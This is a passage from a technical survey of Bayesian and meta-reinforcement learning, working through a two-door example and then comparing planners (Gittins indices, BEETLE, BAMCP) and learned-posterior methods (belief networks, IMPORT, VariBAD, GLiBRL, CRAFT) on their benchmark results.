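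With two moves left, opening a door also reveals the task, so the agent is sure to earn 1 on the last move. This adds 1 to the value of opening each door. If the agent instead reads the sign and then opens the door it points to, it is right with probability 0.9 in either task, so the value of this plan is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.6$.

With three moves left, opening a door now guarantees a reward on each of the two remaining moves. Reading the sign and then following it earns $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$ with probability 0.9 and $0 - 3 + 1 = -2$ with probability 0.1, or 1.6 on average.

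| Moves left | Open left | Open right | Read the sign | Reading is best for $b$ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4b - 3$ | $1 - 4b$ | 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 2 | $4b - 2$ | $2 - 4b$ | 0.6 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| 3 | $4b - 1$ | $3 - 4b$ | 1.6 | 0.35 and 0.65 |

(The values for reading hold wherever reading is best. At more extreme beliefs they can differ, but opening a door is better there anyway.)

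At the prior of 0.6, opening left is worth 1.4, opening right 0.6, and reading 1.6. The Bellman equation also gives 1.6 for reading. After a reading of "A", the belief is 0.931 and the two remaining moves are worth $4 \times 0.931 - 2 = 1.724$, and after a reading of "B", the belief is 0.143 and they are worth 1.429. Weighting these values by the probabilities of the readings gives $0.58 \times 1.724 + 0.42 \times 1.429 = 1.6$. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to read the sign once, open the door it points to, and then open whichever door has turned out to be good.

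The threshold of 0.65 also follows from comparing each action's loss relative to an agent that knows the task, which would earn 3. Opening the wrong door earns 4 less than opening the right one, so opening left at once loses $4(1 - b)$ on average. Reading first loses 1 for the move it uses up, plus 4 with probability 0.1, for an average loss of 1.4. Opening left is better when $4(1 - b) < 1.4$, that is, when $b > 0.65$. The calculation doesn't involve the number of moves, so the threshold stays the same in longer trials.

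An informed policy would never read the sign, because reading it earns 0, while opening the left door in task A or the right door in task B earns 1. Reading the sign is therefore the best first move when the task is unknown, even though it is optimal in neither task. No amount of training on known tasks would produce this move, and neither would choosing between the two informed policies or mixing them. The survey's example of an agent searching for a goal on a circle shows the same difference on a larger scale. If the agent knows where the goal is, it walks straight there, but if it doesn't, it mostly explores the circumference.

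### What information is worth

The *value of information* is the increase in expected return that an observation brings. At a belief of 0.6 with two moves left, the agent's expected return is 0.6. If it could look at the sign once before those moves without using one, its expected return would rise to 1.6, so the look is worth 1.0. Being told the task would raise it to 2, which makes that information worth 1.4.

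An observation has value only if it could change what the agent does. At a belief of 0.98, even a reading of "B" leaves the belief at 0.845, so the agent opens the left door whatever the sign shows, and the reading is worth nothing. On average, an observation never has negative value in this framework, since the agent can always ignore it. The same result follows from the convexity of the value function. With three moves left, the value function is the highest of the three lines $4b - 1$, $3 - 4b$ and 1.6 over the range where they apply, so it is convex, and the average value after the belief changes is at least the value at the starting belief.

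*An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) shows where the Bellman equation takes this into account by comparing it with an equation for pure exploitation. The two are identical except that the value on the right-hand side of the pure-exploitation equation uses the old belief $b$ instead of the updated one. An agent that plans with the pure-exploitation equation still updates its belief as it acts, but its plans don't account for those future updates.

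At the prior in the two-door example, such an agent expects −0.6 from each opening of the left door and 0 from each reading, so it reads the sign. This is the right move, but the agent chooses it only because reading has no penalty. At a belief of 0.7 it still reads, which is worth 1.6, although opening left is worth 1.8, because it overlooks that the door's reward would reveal the task. Suppose instead that reading gives a reward of −0.1 and that the agent may also do nothing, for a reward of 0. The agent then does nothing three times and gets a total reward of 0, whereas reading first is still worth 1.5.

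A common shortcut with the same weakness is to average the possible models into one, solve that model, act, update and repeat. Duff and Barto trace this to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who already saw that if a very good policy looks bad at the start, the agent may never collect the data that would show how good it is. The shortcut does no harm when every action is equally informative, because the agent then learns the same amount whatever it does.

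### Why exact planning soon becomes impossible

The two-door example needs only a few lines of arithmetic because opening a door ends all uncertainty. In most problems, the possible beliefs keep branching with each move. If an MDP has 5 states and 2 actions, and any state can follow any other, each move has 10 possible outcomes (2 actions times 5 next states), so a plan for 10 moves has to cover $10^{10}$ histories. Bellman called this the "problem of the expanding grid".

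Merging histories that lead to the same hyperstate makes planning easier, sometimes much easier. Duff and Barto describe a decision-maker who divides twenty flips between two coins of unknown bias to get as many heads as possible. Each flip has four outcomes (which coin, and heads or tails), so there are $4^{20}$ histories, about a trillion. But the belief depends only on how many heads and tails each coin has shown, and twenty flips can produce only 1,771 sets of counts. A laptop can solve this problem exactly by backward induction.

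An MDP with unknown transitions has a count for each combination of state, action and next state, which is far too many for merging to keep the problem manageable. Dividing the beliefs into a grid also becomes impractical as the number of unknown distributions grows. Poupart and colleagues tried this on a problem with five states, using 100 candidate values for each unknown distribution. One unknown distribution gives 500 combinations of state and candidate, and two give 50,000. When all ten distributions are unknown, there are $5 \times 10^{20}$ combinations, and the program ran out of memory.

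### Gittins indices

In a *multi-armed bandit*, the agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", each of which gives random rewards from an unknown distribution. The arms are independent, and an arm that the agent doesn't choose doesn't change. There is no physical state, so the hyperstate consists only of the beliefs about the arms, but the number of combined beliefs still grows exponentially with the number of arms.

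In the 1970s John Gittins showed that the agent can avoid the combinations altogether. It can compute one number for each arm from the belief about that arm alone, and then always choose the arm with the highest number. For an arm whose belief is $b$, the *Gittins index* is

$$G(b) = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau - 1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau - 1} \gamma^t\right]},$$

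where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop playing the arm, which may depend on what the arm has paid so far. The index is thus the highest reward per unit of discounted time that the agent can get from the arm if it may quit when it likes. It is also the fixed payment per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment and trying the arm.

Suppose an arm gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The best rule is to try it once and quit if the reward is 0. The expected discounted reward is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, and the expected discounted time is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$, so the index is $5/5.5 = 0.91$. The expected reward per pull is only 0.5. If the other arm always gives 0.6, an agent that compares expected rewards per pull chooses that arm forever and earns 6. An agent that uses the index tries the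 unknown arm once and earns $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 6 = 7.7$ on average, so it gains 1.7 by exploring.

The theorem requires independent arms and discounting over an infinite horizon, and the two-door example has neither. The agent learns what is behind the right door by opening the left one, and the sign gives information about both. Most meta-RL problems also have physical states, so an action changes what the agent can do next.

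Duff and Barto proposed using the indices in general MDPs anyway. They treat each action available in the agent's current state as an arm, and one "pull" lasts until the agent returns to that state. The agent takes the action with the highest index and builds a new bandit at the next state. The proposal gives weight to information, but their paper has no experiments to show how well it works.

### BEETLE: planning before acting

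Poupart and colleagues' algorithm, BEETLE, plans in advance by exploiting the shape of the value function. In the two-door example, each plan has a value in task A and a value in task B, so its expected value is a straight line in $b$, and the optimal value is the upper envelope of these lines. When the unknown is a probability $\theta$ instead of a choice between two tasks, a plan's value is a polynomial in $\theta$. For example, if each push opens a sticking door with probability $\theta$, a robot that may push up to twice opens it with probability $\theta + (1 - \theta)\theta = 2\theta - \theta^2$. Each further step multiplies by another unknown probability, so the result is still a polynomial. BEETLE averages this polynomial over a given belief to get the plan's value at that belief.

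BEETLE first simulates a simple or random policy to collect a sample of reachable hyperstates. It then applies the Bellman equation backwards at only those hyperstates, keeping one polynomial for each. Each backward step multiplies the number of terms in a polynomial by up to the number of states, so BEETLE replaces each new polynomial with an approximation built from a fixed set of terms. Once the agent starts acting, it only needs to update its counts and look up the best action, which takes less than 0.3 seconds.

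The main test was a chain of five states. One action moves the agent along the chain, which has a reward of 10 at the end, and the other sends it back to the start for a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and takes the opposite action. The versions of the problem differ in how much the agent has to learn. The figures are average total rewards over 1,000 steps.

| What the agent has to learn | Told the true model | Grid of beliefs | Acting on the average model | BEETLE |
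|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slip probability | 3677 | 3661 | 3642 | 3650 |
| A slip probability for each action | 3677 | 3651 | 3257 | 3648 |
| All transition probabilities | 3677 | out of memory | 3078 | 1754 |

With a single slip probability, the agent learns the same thing from either action, so it has no reason to explore, and acting on the average model is optimal. With one probability per action, the agent has to try an action to learn about it, and planning for this adds about 390 to the score. When everything is unknown, BEETLE does much worse than acting on the average model, because its precomputed policy has to suit too many possible models. A prior closer to the truth helped, but erratically. As Poupart and colleagues made the prior more informative, BEETLE's score rose from 1754 to 3453, fell to 2034, and then rose to 3656.

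Another test of BEETLE simulated a system that gives spoken prompts to people with cognitive disabilities while they wash their hands. Each user responds differently, and the system can only learn how by interacting with them. With eight unknown parameters, BEETLE scored 1082 out of a possible 1153, while acting on the average model scored 991. With 270 unknown parameters, BEETLE scored only 385 out of 1083.

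### BAMCP: planning at every move

Guez and colleagues plan afresh before every move, and only for the hyperstates that could follow the present one. Their algorithm, BAMCP, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind the strongest Go programs of the time. Each node of the tree stands for a possible future history. For each action at each node, the program stores how often it has tried the action and the average return that followed. To choose a move, BAMCP repeats this cycle until its time runs out:

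1. It draws one complete MDP from the agent's current posterior.
2. Starting from the present history, it picks the action with the highest score $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / N_a}$. Here $Q$ is the average return so far, $N$ is the number of visits to the node, $N_a$ is the number of times it has tried this action there, and $c$ is a constant. The square root favours actions that it has seldom tried.
3. It samples the next state from the MDP it drew, moves to the matching node, and picks again.
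4. When it reaches a node that is not yet in the tree, it adds the node and plays on with a simple default policy to get a rough estimate of the remaining return.
5. It updates the averages for all the actions it took on the way.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the root, observes the real result, updates its posterior, and starts a new search.

BAMCP never updates a belief inside the tree, although the Bellman equation requires the updated belief at every hyperstate. It doesn't need to, because each task's share of the simulations that reach a node matches its posterior probability there. Suppose that 1,000 simulations of the two-door example begin by reading the sign. About 600 use task A and 400 use task B. The sign shows "A" in 540 of the first group and 40 of the second, so task A makes up $540/580 = 93.1\%$ of the simulations that reach the node "read, saw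 A", which is exactly its posterior probability. Guez and colleagues prove that the same holds at every node, so BAMCP avoids thousands of computationally intensive applications of Bayes' rule.

The proof requires that the choice of action not depend on which MDP the simulation drew. BAMCP satisfies this because it stores its averages by history, and a history doesn't include the task. If the program instead solved each sampled MDP and followed the solution, every simulation would act like an informed policy, and none would ever read the sign. (Posterior sampling, which acts in the real task as if one drawn task were the true one, has this limitation.)

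With enough simulations, BAMCP's values converge to the optimal ones, up to a small error from ignoring the distant future. Guez and colleagues checked this on bandits, where Gittins indices give the optimal choice. In one test the agent chose between a certain reward of 0.5 and an arm that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability, with $\gamma = 0.95$. When the belief about that arm is a Beta distribution with parameters 17 and 19, its expected reward is 0.47, but its index is 0.504, so the agent should choose it. BAMCP needs many simulations to get such close cases right. It has no guarantee for a limited number of simulations, and it can take a long time to find a good plan among bad ones.

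BAMCP scored highest on all the standard problems tested, though its lead on the easiest was negligible (387.6 against 386). Its lead was large in a 264-state maze where the agent collects flags. With up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, its total reward over 20,000 steps averaged 965, compared with 671 for the best of the three rival planners that Guez and colleagues ran and 818 for the best earlier result they quote. Part of the advantage came from sampling only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs, which made the search in the maze 35 times faster.

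This trick also let Guez and colleagues plan on an infinite grid, where sampling a complete MDP would be impossible. Each row and column has its own hidden parameter, and the probability of a reward in a cell is the product of its row and column parameters. A reward in one cell is therefore evidence about every other cell in the same row or column. When they gave the agent a prior with the row and column parameters swapped, it collected less reward, however long it planned.

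All these planners become slow as problems grow, and like the exact posterior, they need explicit task models. You and Kurniawati give both as reasons why recent deep Bayesian methods learn the models with neural networks instead. On the infinite grid, even the posterior at the root had no formula, so Guez and colleagues had to approximate it with a separate sampling procedure before each search.

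## Training a network to estimate the posterior

A designer who cannot write down the probabilities for every task can still use a simulator to generate as many example histories as necessary, then train a network on them to output an approximate posterior. This is called *amortised inference*. Most of the computation happens during meta-training. At test time, the network needs only one pass for each new observation, instead of computing the posterior from scratch.

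The designer must choose what the network learns to predict. If the training tasks come with labels, such as the position of the goal, the network can predict those. Otherwise, it can predict the rewards and states that the agent will see.

### Learning from task labels

Humplik and colleagues train a *belief network* to predict the task from the history of the episode, using the true task as a label. These labels are available because the training program draws each task itself and can store it with the history.

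Every label names a single task, so one might expect the network to learn to name a single task too, with full confidence. It doesn't, because the same history comes up again with other labels. Meta-training first draws a task from the prior and then a history from that task, so the probability of a pair is

$$p(M)\,p(h \mid M) = p(h)\,p(M \mid h).$$

The right-hand side describes drawing the same pairs in the opposite order, first the history and then a task from the posterior for that history. Each label is therefore an exact random draw from the posterior, even if nobody can compute the posterior. As in BAMCP's simulations, about 93.1% of the two-door training episodes that begin with a reading of "A" have the label "task A".

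To learn this number, the network minimises the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true task. If it outputs $q$ for task A after one reading of "A", its average loss is $-(0.931 \ln q + 0.069 \ln(1 - q))$. This comes to 0.539 if the network stays at the prior of 0.6, and to 0.477 if it is far too confident and outputs 0.999. The lowest possible value, 0.251, is at $q = 0.931$. The same holds for any number of tasks, because

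$$\mathbb{E}_{p(M \mid h)}\big[-\log q(M \mid h)\big] = H\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big).$$

The first term is the entropy of the true posterior, which does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$ that is zero only when the two are equal. Minimising the log loss therefore brings the output as close to the true posterior as the network's form allows.

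That form can be limiting. When the label has several parts, Humplik and colleagues' network predicts each part separately, and they expect this to overstate the uncertainty. Suppose the task is a two-digit code and the evidence leaves only 12 and 98, equally likely. Separate predictions make the first digit equally likely to be 1 or 9 and the second equally likely to be 2 or 8, so 18 and 92 each get a probability of one quarter even though the evidence rules them out.

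The belief network can also learn from old data, because the posterior for a given history doesn't depend on the policy that produced it. Humplik and colleagues keep histories and labels in a buffer and train the belief network on them alongside the policy.

However, changing the policy changes which histories are common. A network of limited size fits the histories in the buffer best, and these may differ from the ones the current agent produces. The paper's remedy is an *information bottleneck*, a layer that adds noise to the network's internal summary, with a penalty on how much information gets through. In a test where a point had to find a target on a semicircle, a stronger bottleneck brought the loss on current histories closer to the loss on stored ones, and the agent learned faster.

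### Keeping the policy's gradient out

The policy takes the belief network's output as input. Humplik and colleagues block the reinforcement learning gradient from passing through that input into the belief network. Otherwise, the log loss and the return would both train the belief network, and the balance between them would need tuning.

The return is also a poor training signal for the posterior. With three moves left in the two-door example, an agent should open the left door whether its belief is 0.7 or 0.99. The log loss trains the network to distinguish these two beliefs, but reward does so only weakly. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* adds that policy updates are noisy. If these updates reached the belief network, the meaning of the policy's input would keep shifting during training.

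Humplik and colleagues also built an agent with an "auxiliary head", in which the label loss trains the same layers that choose the actions. It did worse than the agent with a separate belief network on a bandit and on their hardest task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training those layers on the label loss, though, because only the belief-network agent has a whole network devoted to inferring the task.

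The policy receives the belief network's last hidden layer instead of the predicted probabilities. This layer holds more information than the output, which may be only a pair of coordinates. In early trials, giving the policy a sample from the learned posterior worked less well. In most of the experiments, the policy also had its own recurrent memory, so it could retain information the belief network left out.

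### Which labels worked best

Humplik and colleagues compared four kinds of label:

- a description of the task, such as the goal's position;
- the action that an expert trained on that one task would take;
- the index of the task in the training set;
- an embedding, which is a vector that stands for the task and comes from an earlier round of training.

The last three require less knowledge than the first, because the designer only needs to be able to return to a particular training task, for example to train an expert on it.

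The first comparison used a bandit with 20 arms and 100 pulls. The description was the list of all the arms' reward probabilities, and the expert's action was to pull the best arm. Both labels improved on a recurrent agent trained on reward alone, but the description helped more. Until an agent has found the best arm, it also needs to know how good the other arms might be.

In Numpad, the hardest test, a ball rolls over a three-by-three grid of tiles and has to visit them in an unknown order. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each further part of the sequence. Tiles light up while it follows the sequence correctly and go dark when it makes a mistake. To do well, it must remember both the longest correct sequence so far and its failed attempts to extend it, some of them more than 100 steps ago. During training, the agent could see a random part of the sequence, which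 made the basic movements easier to learn. It saw none of the sequence during evaluation.

Agents trained on 90% of Numpad's 704 possible sequences, with the rest held out for validation. The description worked best here too. The other three labels also helped, but agents trained on expert actions or embeddings overfitted more to the training sequences. Even with over 600 training tasks, no agent generalised fully to the validation tasks, whereas 100 training tasks were typically enough in the simpler environments.

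In the Numpad task family, successive tiles in a sequence are always neighbours. The belief network learned this rule from the labels, as its predictions show. Once the agent had found that the first tile was in the lower left corner and the second in the middle of the bottom row, the network gave high probability only to neighbouring tiles for the third.

Four more tests used simulated robots: a cheetah that had to run at an unknown speed, a ball and a four-legged robot that each had to find a target on a semicircle, and a ball that had to find a hidden target using random rewards. In the last test, the reward was 1 with a probability that fell with distance from the target, so the agent needed several observations even to estimate the distance. In all four, the agent trained with task descriptions did better than every agent trained without labels.

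### Labels with too much or too little detail

Every digit of a Numpad sequence affects the reward, but a simulator's description of a task often includes details that do not, such as most of the differences between two kitchens. If each label in the two-door example also recorded the pattern on the floor, the log loss would train the network to predict the pattern as much as the good door.

A task index does not show how similar two tasks are. If tasks 17 and 18 have almost the same goal, the network still has to learn about each one separately. A new task has no index, so the network can only represent it as a mixture of training tasks.

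Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, propose a method, IMPORT, that learns its own description of the task from an informed policy. It has three networks. A task encoder $f_\mu$ turns the label into a short vector. A recurrent history encoder $f_H$ turns the history into a vector of the same size. A shared policy head $\phi$ takes the state and either of these vectors and chooses an action. With the task encoder, $\phi$ forms an informed policy, which learns quickly because it knows the task. With the history encoder, it forms the policy that the agent uses at test time. Training maximises

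$$J(\phi \circ f_H) \;+\; \lambda\, J(\phi \circ f_\mu) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big\| f_\mu(M) - f_H(h_t) \big\|^2\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term pulls the history's vector towards the task's vector, and its gradient changes only the history encoder. The task encoder learns purely from return, so it can ignore whatever doesn't affect the informed policy's actions. Two tasks that differ only in the floor pattern can share a vector.

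The last term trains the history encoder to output the mean of the task vectors, weighted by the posterior, because the expected squared distance is smallest when $f_H(h_t)$ equals that mean. If task A has the vector +1 and task B has −1, the best output after one reading of "A" is $0.931 - 0.069 = 0.862$, from which the policy could recover the belief. But an average can hide uncertainty. With three tasks at −1, 0 and +1, an output of 0 could mean certainty about the middle task or a tie between the outer two.

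An uninformed agent may also need information that an informed policy doesn't use. For example, an agent may face a series of door pairs, each with a sign, and the signs are reversed in some tasks. The informed policy never uses the signs, so its task vector can leave out whether they are reversed. An agent that doesn't know the task needs to learn this at the first pair, because it helps at all the others. In both cases, only the first term of the objective, the agent's own return, can train the history encoder to keep the missing information.

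Kamienny and colleagues compared IMPORT with task inference on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 100 steps. The cart's weight, the pole's length and other properties vary between tasks. The results below are for tasks that stayed fixed during the episode, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Label in training | Task inference | IMPORT |
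|---|---|---|
| Physical parameters | 90.4 (0.5) | 96.4 (2.9) |
| Index, 10 training tasks | 88.6 (4.4) | 77.1 (17.8) |
| Index, 100 training tasks | 85.2 (7.5) | 90.1 (1.5) |

IMPORT scored higher than task inference in two of the three settings and lower in the one with only 10 indexed tasks, where its runs varied widely. With three runs per method, differences of this size are weak evidence. The gaps were larger when the task could change at random during an episode. With 100 indexed tasks and a 10% chance of a change at each step, IMPORT scored 88.3 and task inference scored 71.2. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm and loses a point for each step it takes. With a 5% chance of a change, IMPORT scored −101.7 on Acrobot and task inference scored −223.6.

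In a maze with two possible goals and a sign that shows the correct one, IMPORT also learned faster than task inference. As in the two-door example, the best policy is to visit the sign first.

The task-inference method in these comparisons trains one recurrent network on both the return and the label loss. This makes it closer to Humplik and colleagues' auxiliary-head agent than to their agent with a separate belief network, which they found stronger. The results therefore support learning the description of the task, but they do not show whether IMPORT would beat task inference with a separate belief network.

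### VariBAD: learning the belief without labels

IMPORT still needs at least an index for each training task. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, do without labels altogether. Their method represents the task by a vector $m$ that nobody observes, called a latent variable. The vector should contain whatever is needed to predict the task's rewards and transitions. VariBAD has three parts:

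1. The *encoder*, a recurrent network, reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over $m$, written $q(m \mid h_t)$. This is the approximate belief.
2. The *decoder* takes a value of $m$ drawn from this Gaussian and predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reward from these and the next state.
3. The *policy* takes the current state together with the mean and variance, so it has access to the uncertainty as well as the best guess.

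Let $\tau$ stand for all the states and rewards of a whole trial, given the agent's actions. The encoder and decoder should together make $\log p(\tau)$ as high as possible, where $p(\tau) = \int p(m)\, p(\tau \mid m)\, dm$. This integral has no formula, because the decoder is a neural network. The way round it is to multiply and divide by $q$ inside the integral, which turns it into an average over $q$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

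$$\log p(\tau) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(m)\,p(\tau \mid m)}{q(m \mid h_t)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(m)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, and training maximises it by drawing samples of $m$. Its first term measures how well the decoder predicts, and splits into a sum over steps:

$$\log p(\tau \mid m) = \log p(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_i \big[\log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, m) + \log p(r_i \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\big].$$

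The second term is a charge for moving away from the prior, so the encoder should become more certain only if this improves the predictions enough. (If the decoder learns to predict without using $m$, the encoder can avoid the charge by putting nothing into it, a fault known as posterior collapse.)

VariBAD starts from a standard Gaussian prior. At each later step, it replaces the prior in the second term with the encoder's previous output, to imitate the one-step Bayesian update. Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021) report in the journal version of the paper that this works better than keeping the same prior throughout.

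The full objective is the agent's expected return plus a weight times the sum of the ELBOs for all steps. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues block the policy's gradient from reaching the encoder, which makes the weight unnecessary and speeds up training. The policy learns only from its latest episodes, while the encoder and decoder learn from a larger store of old ones. The decoder is not needed at test time.

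### Why VariBAD predicts the future

The encoder receives the history only up to step $t$, but the decoder has to predict the whole trial, including later steps. If the decoder predicted only the past, $m$ could simply record the rewards the agent had already seen. Predicting the future as well forces the encoder to infer something about places the agent hasn't visited yet.

This has a side effect on the belief. For a fixed decoder and a fixed prior, the distribution that maximises the ELBO at step $t$ is

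$$q^*(m \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(m)\; p(\text{past} \mid m)\; \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{future} \mid m)\big]\Big),$$

where the expectation is over the futures that can follow $h_t$. Bayes' rule contains the first two factors but not the third. Suppose that $m$ can only be "task A" or "task B", that the decoder is correct, and that the agent has read "A" once and will read the sign once more. The third factor then multiplies the odds of task A by 4.55, and the belief comes out as 0.984 instead of 0.931. The result is too confident, as though the agent had already seen part of the next reading.

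A continuous $m$ with a learned decoder can avoid this error. The decoder can treat some values of $m$ as states of partial knowledge, such as "93% sure of task A", and make suitably cautious predictions for them. But $m$ then describes the agent's knowledge about the task rather than the task itself, so the Gaussian is not literally a posterior over tasks. The decoder's predictions, which Zintgraf and colleagues examine in their gridworld, are a safer guide to the agent's beliefs.

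Training with labels and training with the ELBO also lead to different errors when the network cannot represent the true posterior. With labels, the log loss is large when the network gives too little probability to the true task, so a network that must output a single Gaussian spreads it over all the likely tasks. With the ELBO, if the decoder predicts only the past, the gap between the ELBO and $\log p(\tau)$ is the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, the reverse of the one that training with labels minimizes. This divergence is large when $q$ gives probability to tasks that the evidence has ruled out. If the goal could be either far to the left or far to the right, a Gaussian trained with the ELBO may cover one side and miss the other.

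### How VariBAD performed

The gridworld has 25 cells, one of which is the goal. The agent starts in a corner, and the goal can be anywhere except close to the start. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for every other step. An episode lasts 15 steps. VariBAD, with a five-dimensional $m$, was trained to maximise its return over four episodes in the same grid.

Before the first move, the decoder's predictions matched the true prior. The predicted probability of reward then fell to zero for each cell the agent visited without finding the goal, and the agent searched the remaining cells. Once it found the goal, the variance of $m$ dropped almost to zero. The predicted probabilities were generally slightly too high, according to the journal version. Over 20 runs, VariBAD's return was close to that of a hand-coded Bayes-optimal agent. From the second episode on, the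 Bayes-optimal agent matched an agent that knew the goal, and VariBAD did so from the third.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested VariBAD in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated ant or cheetah had to run forwards or backwards, a cheetah had to reach an unknown speed, and a walking robot had randomly varied physical properties. Within its first episode, VariBAD performed nearly as well as a policy that was given the task. Of the other methods, only RL² adapted within one episode, though it did less well on the cheetah direction task and learned more slowly and less stably. PEARL took until the third episode to adapt.

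The small gap to the informed policy also means that not knowing the task hurts performance only slightly in these tests. An animal that can run only forwards or backwards soon finds out from its rewards which direction is right. The gridworld is a better test of the belief, because there the agent has to plan a search. The journal version added harder problems from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. VariBAD fully solved two of the three tasks in Meta-World's ML1 benchmark, which no earlier method had done.

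### GLiBRL: an exact posterior over learned features

VariBAD needs a lower bound because its decoder is too complicated for exact inference. GLiBRL, which You and Kurniawati first released in December 2025, makes the last step of the prediction linear, so that the exact update for its weights applies and the integral has a formula. For the rewards $r$ from $N$ transitions in one task, the logarithm of their probability is, up to a constant,

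$$\log p(r) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log |\Lambda_N| + \nu_N \log \tfrac{\Omega_N}{2}\Big).$$

Here $\Lambda_N = \Lambda_0 + C^\top C$, as in the posterior update, and $\nu_N$ is the number of transitions plus a constant from the prior. $\Omega_N$ grows with the part of the rewards that the features do not explain, so the formula gives a higher value to features that fit the rewards. Its first term penalises large and varied features that could fit anything. A similar formula applies to the next states. Training adjusts the feature network to maximise the sum of the two formulas over all training tasks, with a small penalty on the size of the features.

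By the chain rule, the probability of all the data is the product of each observation's probability under the belief held just before it arrived. GLiBRL therefore learns the features that make exact Bayesian updating predict best. It needs no encoder and no samples of a latent variable.

The policy receives only the means of the weights from this exact posterior, after some rearrangement, and scales them to a length of about one. Adding the covariances made training very unstable (You and Kurniawati). On Meta-World, the unscaled means and a learned summary of them both gave low success rates, and the scaling accounted for most of the improvement.

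This is theoretically surprising. The prior mean is zero, so the mean weights are short while the agent has little data and tend to grow as it learns more. Their length therefore roughly tracks the agent's confidence, and the scaling removes most of this information. In the two-door example, an agent that knew only which task was more likely could not distinguish a belief of 0.62, at which it should first read the sign, from one of 0.99, at which it should open a door. You and Kurniawati leave it to future work to find a way to give the policy the uncertainty too.

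You and Kurniawati tested GLiBRL on two Meta-World benchmarks, ML10 and ML45, which have 10 and 45 training tasks. Each also has five test tasks that the agent does not see in training. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on both benchmarks. But when they ranked the methods on each ML10 test task and averaged the ranks over training, MAML did slightly better, with an average rank of 2.25 against 2.50 for GLiBRL and 3.94 for VariBAD. On ML45, GLiBRL was first with 2.32, followed by MAML with 2.48.

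On the MuJoCo running tasks, GLiBRL matched or beat RL², VariBAD and a transformer-based method after a tenth as many training steps, with returns up to 1.5 times as high. It may have needed fewer steps partly because it used SAC, a learning algorithm that can reuse old data, while the others used PPO, which learns only from fresh data. The comparison with PEARL is fairer because both methods used SAC for a million steps, and GLiBRL's return was up to 1.8 times as high as PEARL's.

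More accurate predictions did not always lead to better behaviour. You and Kurniawati compared two versions of GLiBRL, one that models the noise in each part of the state separately and one that also models how the noise in different parts is related. The first had more success on ML10 and the second on ML45, but in both cases the more successful version had larger prediction errors. They suggest this is probably because a better policy brings the robot into more varied contact with objects, which is harder to predict.

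### A transformer that ignores the actions

CRAFT, the system in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, also dates from December 2025. It keeps VariBAD's Gaussian belief and a form of its lower bound, but replaces the recurrent encoder with a transformer that doesn't take actions as input. A recurrent network has to carry everything forward in one memory, which makes events from long ago harder to use, whereas each step in a transformer can draw directly on any earlier step, with learned weights that depend on the content.

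One part of CRAFT's transformer reads the states and another reads the rewards. A third part combines them, using the states to determine which rewards matter. The result is the mean and variance of a five-dimensional Gaussian. A small network then predicts the reward for a single step from the state and a sample from the Gaussian, whereas VariBAD predicts the whole trial. A second version of CRAFT also predicts the next state.

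The tests used ML10, with 50 variants of each task. SDVT, one of the competing methods, extends VariBAD by breaking tasks into subtasks and training the policy further on imagined combinations of them.

| Method | Success on the 10 training tasks | Success on the 5 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, predicting reward only | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| CRAFT, predicting reward and next state | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| SDVT | 0.66 | 0.24 |
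| VariBAD | 0.45 | 0.10 |

CRAFT did much better than VariBAD, but the two differ in network, input and prediction target, so the table cannot show which change helped. The two versions of CRAFT are easier to compare. Adding the next state as a prediction target lowered success on the training tasks from 69% to 58%. The paper attributes this drop to the additional target constraining the latent variable too much. As with the floor pattern in a label, the belief then has to carry information that the policy may not need. The effect varied by task, though. Adding the target lowered the robot's success at inserting a peg from 53% to 18%, but raised its success at opening a window from 82% to 99%.

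All four methods did poorly on the test tasks. A network trained on ten tasks can identify a new one only to the extent that the new task resembles them. After training on tasks that included closing a drawer, CRAFT opened a drawer in 43% of attempts but pulled a lever in less than 1%.

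## Ways of acting on an estimated posterior

An agent with a posterior over tasks, exact or learned, still has to decide how to act on it. It can condition its policy on the whole posterior, as VariBAD does. It can use *posterior sampling*, drawing one task at random from the posterior and acting for a while as if that task were the true one. It can act as if the most likely task were the true one. Or it can explore first, ignoring reward, and then use what it has learned.

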